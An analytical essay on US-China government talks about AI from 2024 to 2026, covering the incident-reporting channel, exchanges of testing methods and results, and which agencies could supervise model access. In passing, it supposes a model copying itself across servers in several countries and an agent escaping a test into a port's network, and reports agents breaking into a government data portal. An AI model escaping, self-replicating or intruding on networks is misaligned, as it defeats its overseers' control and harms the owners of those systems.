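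In an emergency, finding the cause might be worth letting a rival's engineers learn something useful. For example, if a model were copying itself between servers in several countries, both governments would want to stop it quickly, even at that risk. The agreement should specify in advance who can authorise technical help in an emergency, since otherwise an engineer may end up deciding.

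## Government talks on AI between Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

Only the US and Chinese governments could agree in advance on who may authorise emergency help with a rival's AI model. They have held official talks on AI since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They have not published a definition of an incident, and none of their announcements deals with access to models.

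### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion therefore drifted towards politics and trade.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis from an American institute, disputes part of this, describing the American side as generalists too, with neither the technical capacity to assess frontier models nor any authority over them. Chhabra and Center both held technology posts, but they and their staff may not have been able to test a model. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

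In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. It was easy to agree on because neither side had to give anything up or let anyone inspect its weapons.

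### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The two governments agreed to resume talks when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but they described the result differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and critical minerals but does not mention AI. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said separately that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations sees a similar difference across the whole summit, with Washington promoting deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

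Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, but Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early.

Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same two measures in similar terms (AFP, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). This is the firmest agreement so far, because both governments put it in writing. Both also called the meeting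 due in November the "next" one, so they apparently counted New York as the first.

The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name matters little, but the differing accounts are a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

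### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that at least minimal safety measures would be good. When they asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day in Washington, he announced that the two would have "joint guardrails" but again gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

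Bessent went further in a television interview that day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These limits differ, since a drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. No written statement from the summit included either limit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with both, but for now Bessent's description is an American account of an oral understanding.

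The New York meeting appears to be the only one on AI that the two delegations have held since Trump returned to office, apart from the Commerce Department's July meetings in Chengdu about distillation. The leaders discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit, but no separate meeting of experts appears in accounts of it. By early December there was no public sign that the incident channel was working, though the governments could have opened it without announcing it.

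Neither government has published the details that would determine whether the channel would help. Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese port's network. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers it unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

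An American official could tell Beijing which addresses the agent was using and when the developer had stopped it, and port staff could check both against their own records. But first the developer would have to tell the official, and the official would need to know whom to call. The investor Stephen Wu therefore asks how the text defines an incident and who would handle the calls on each side. A government could also report a real attack as an accident. Technical details that the victim can check would make this harder, though not impossible.

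### Methods, results and models

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would be exchanging methods, which would not require either side to share its results or let the other test its models.

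Suppose both governments want to know whether a new model could break into a power company. American testers could explain how they build a simulated network, which tools they give the model and what they count as success. Chinese testers could then run the same test on Alibaba's next model without sharing the score. The Americans would reveal what worries them, how well they can test for it and perhaps a technique that also improves products.

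American officials could discuss public tests such as ExploitBench with their Chinese counterparts, but probably not the classified test of hacking ability they use for their own decisions. An executive order of June 2026 set up that test to decide which models need special government assessment. According to the Asia Society, it is secret because its thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations.

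Exchanging results would reveal more. If Washington told Beijing that an unreleased model had completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, Chinese power companies could prepare for it, but Chinese developers would also learn how far behind they were. Beijing would have to trust that the figure was accurate.

The two governments would also have to agree on a method for calculating the figure before they could compare results. If a model succeeds in 20 per cent of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent. One government might therefore report 20 per cent and the other 89 per cent for models of equal ability.

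Testing each other's models would reveal the most. Chinese testers with access to Mythos could check Anthropic's claims about it, but they could also find undisclosed abilities and save its answers for training. Washington would gain less from a mutual right to test because it can already download many Chinese models. Its main gain would be access to closed models such as Alibaba's latest flagship.

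The two governments could start modestly by each running the same public test on models its own developers have already released, and publishing the scores. Outsiders could check many of the scores, and neither government would reveal much that the other could not find out itself.

### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander want to limit the talks to methods. They favour "parallel" action, a term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would share what it knows about hacking, weapons and unreliable models, then decide its own response. Neither would offer concessions, and the talks would leave out export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models, including the Mythos access that Anthropic had refused.

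This spares each side from having to check whether the other has kept a promise, but it offers little assurance. Officials from either country could listen to the other's presentation on testing for biological weapons risk and then let a developer release a model without running the tests.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Such limits would offer more assurance if each side could verify them, but verification methods are still at an early stage. McGuire also wants tighter export controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible, and argues that they would not prevent cooperation on safety. That is plausible for an exchange of testing methods but much less so for limits on development, because Beijing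 would be accepting them from a government that was also restricting its access to chips.

Paul Triolo proposes a mechanism for managing crises, with agreed red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander considered this too ambitious until the two sides had built some trust. But accidents can happen before then, and the governments agreed on an incident channel a little over two months later. Red lines will be harder to agree on, since one on model theft, for example, would reopen the argument over whether distillation is theft.

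Keeping access off the agenda may protect the talks, but it leaves companies that want ordinary API access with no official forum. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi set up in May might be a better place to discuss the shipping company in Ningbo and its customs forms. The White House says the board's remit covers "non-sensitive goods", so the governments would have to extend it to services.

### Chinese objections

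The US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had caused.

Cui Fan, a trade professor at the University of International Business and Economics, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while keeping its own technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent would probably agree, since in his November interview he called American developers' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

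If the two countries exchanged results, a Shanghai laboratory would have a reason not to report that a new Chinese model was good at hacking, because Washington might use the report to justify more restrictions. The governments could agree not to base sanctions on exchanged results, but American officials would find it hard to ignore a danger they had learned about.

Chinese researchers also argue that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it. They are right about closed models, but American officials may hear the argument as a demand for sensitive technology. According to the Asia Society, Beijing sees the close cooperation between Washington and American developers as a sign that the developers are becoming part of the national-security state. Each government can therefore see the other's safety testing as preparation for something else.

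Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese state media and commentators claim Washington sought the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expect more controls to make China more self-sufficient. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP nearly the opposite, that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident of the American lead. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising.

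### Who could approve and supervise access

The Asia Society argues that the talks face a practical obstacle besides mistrust. In each country, few people have both authority and the knowledge to test frontier models.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has more of this expertise than any other American agency, but it cannot license or block a model, and developers give it access voluntarily. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for talks with Beijing. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and his department has little experience with AI.

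In China, the internet regulator approves public chatbots, the industry ministry sets technical standards and the commerce ministry handles export controls. None specialises in testing frontier models. The foreign ministry can speak for China at the talks but cannot direct the security services or the army. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is a network that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American Entity List, which would make its participation awkward.

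The gap is probably smaller for foreign access than for the release of new models. The Commerce Department includes CAISI and BIS, the export-control bureau, and its June order to Anthropic showed how fast it can act. For a supervised scan of the Chengdu hospital group's software, CAISI could advise on which model to use, BIS could confirm in writing that the scan is permitted, and Anthropic could run the session and keep the logs. CAISI could inspect those logs if Anthropic agreed in the contract.

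The Chinese side would be harder to arrange. The internet regulator would have to accept that the hospital's code was going to an American company. Somebody would also have to promise that the security services would not demand the report before software makers had fixed the flaws, and the foreign ministry could not enforce that promise. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, might be able to enforce it, because he sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send him to the talks and worry that he would make them political. His rank would help with such a promise, if he brought people who understood the tests.

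The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years. It also stresses staff continuity, because American agencies change their leaders with each administration. The Geneva channel was only eight months old when Biden left office, so written terms and named technical offices would give a new arrangement a better chance of outlasting Bessent's tenure.
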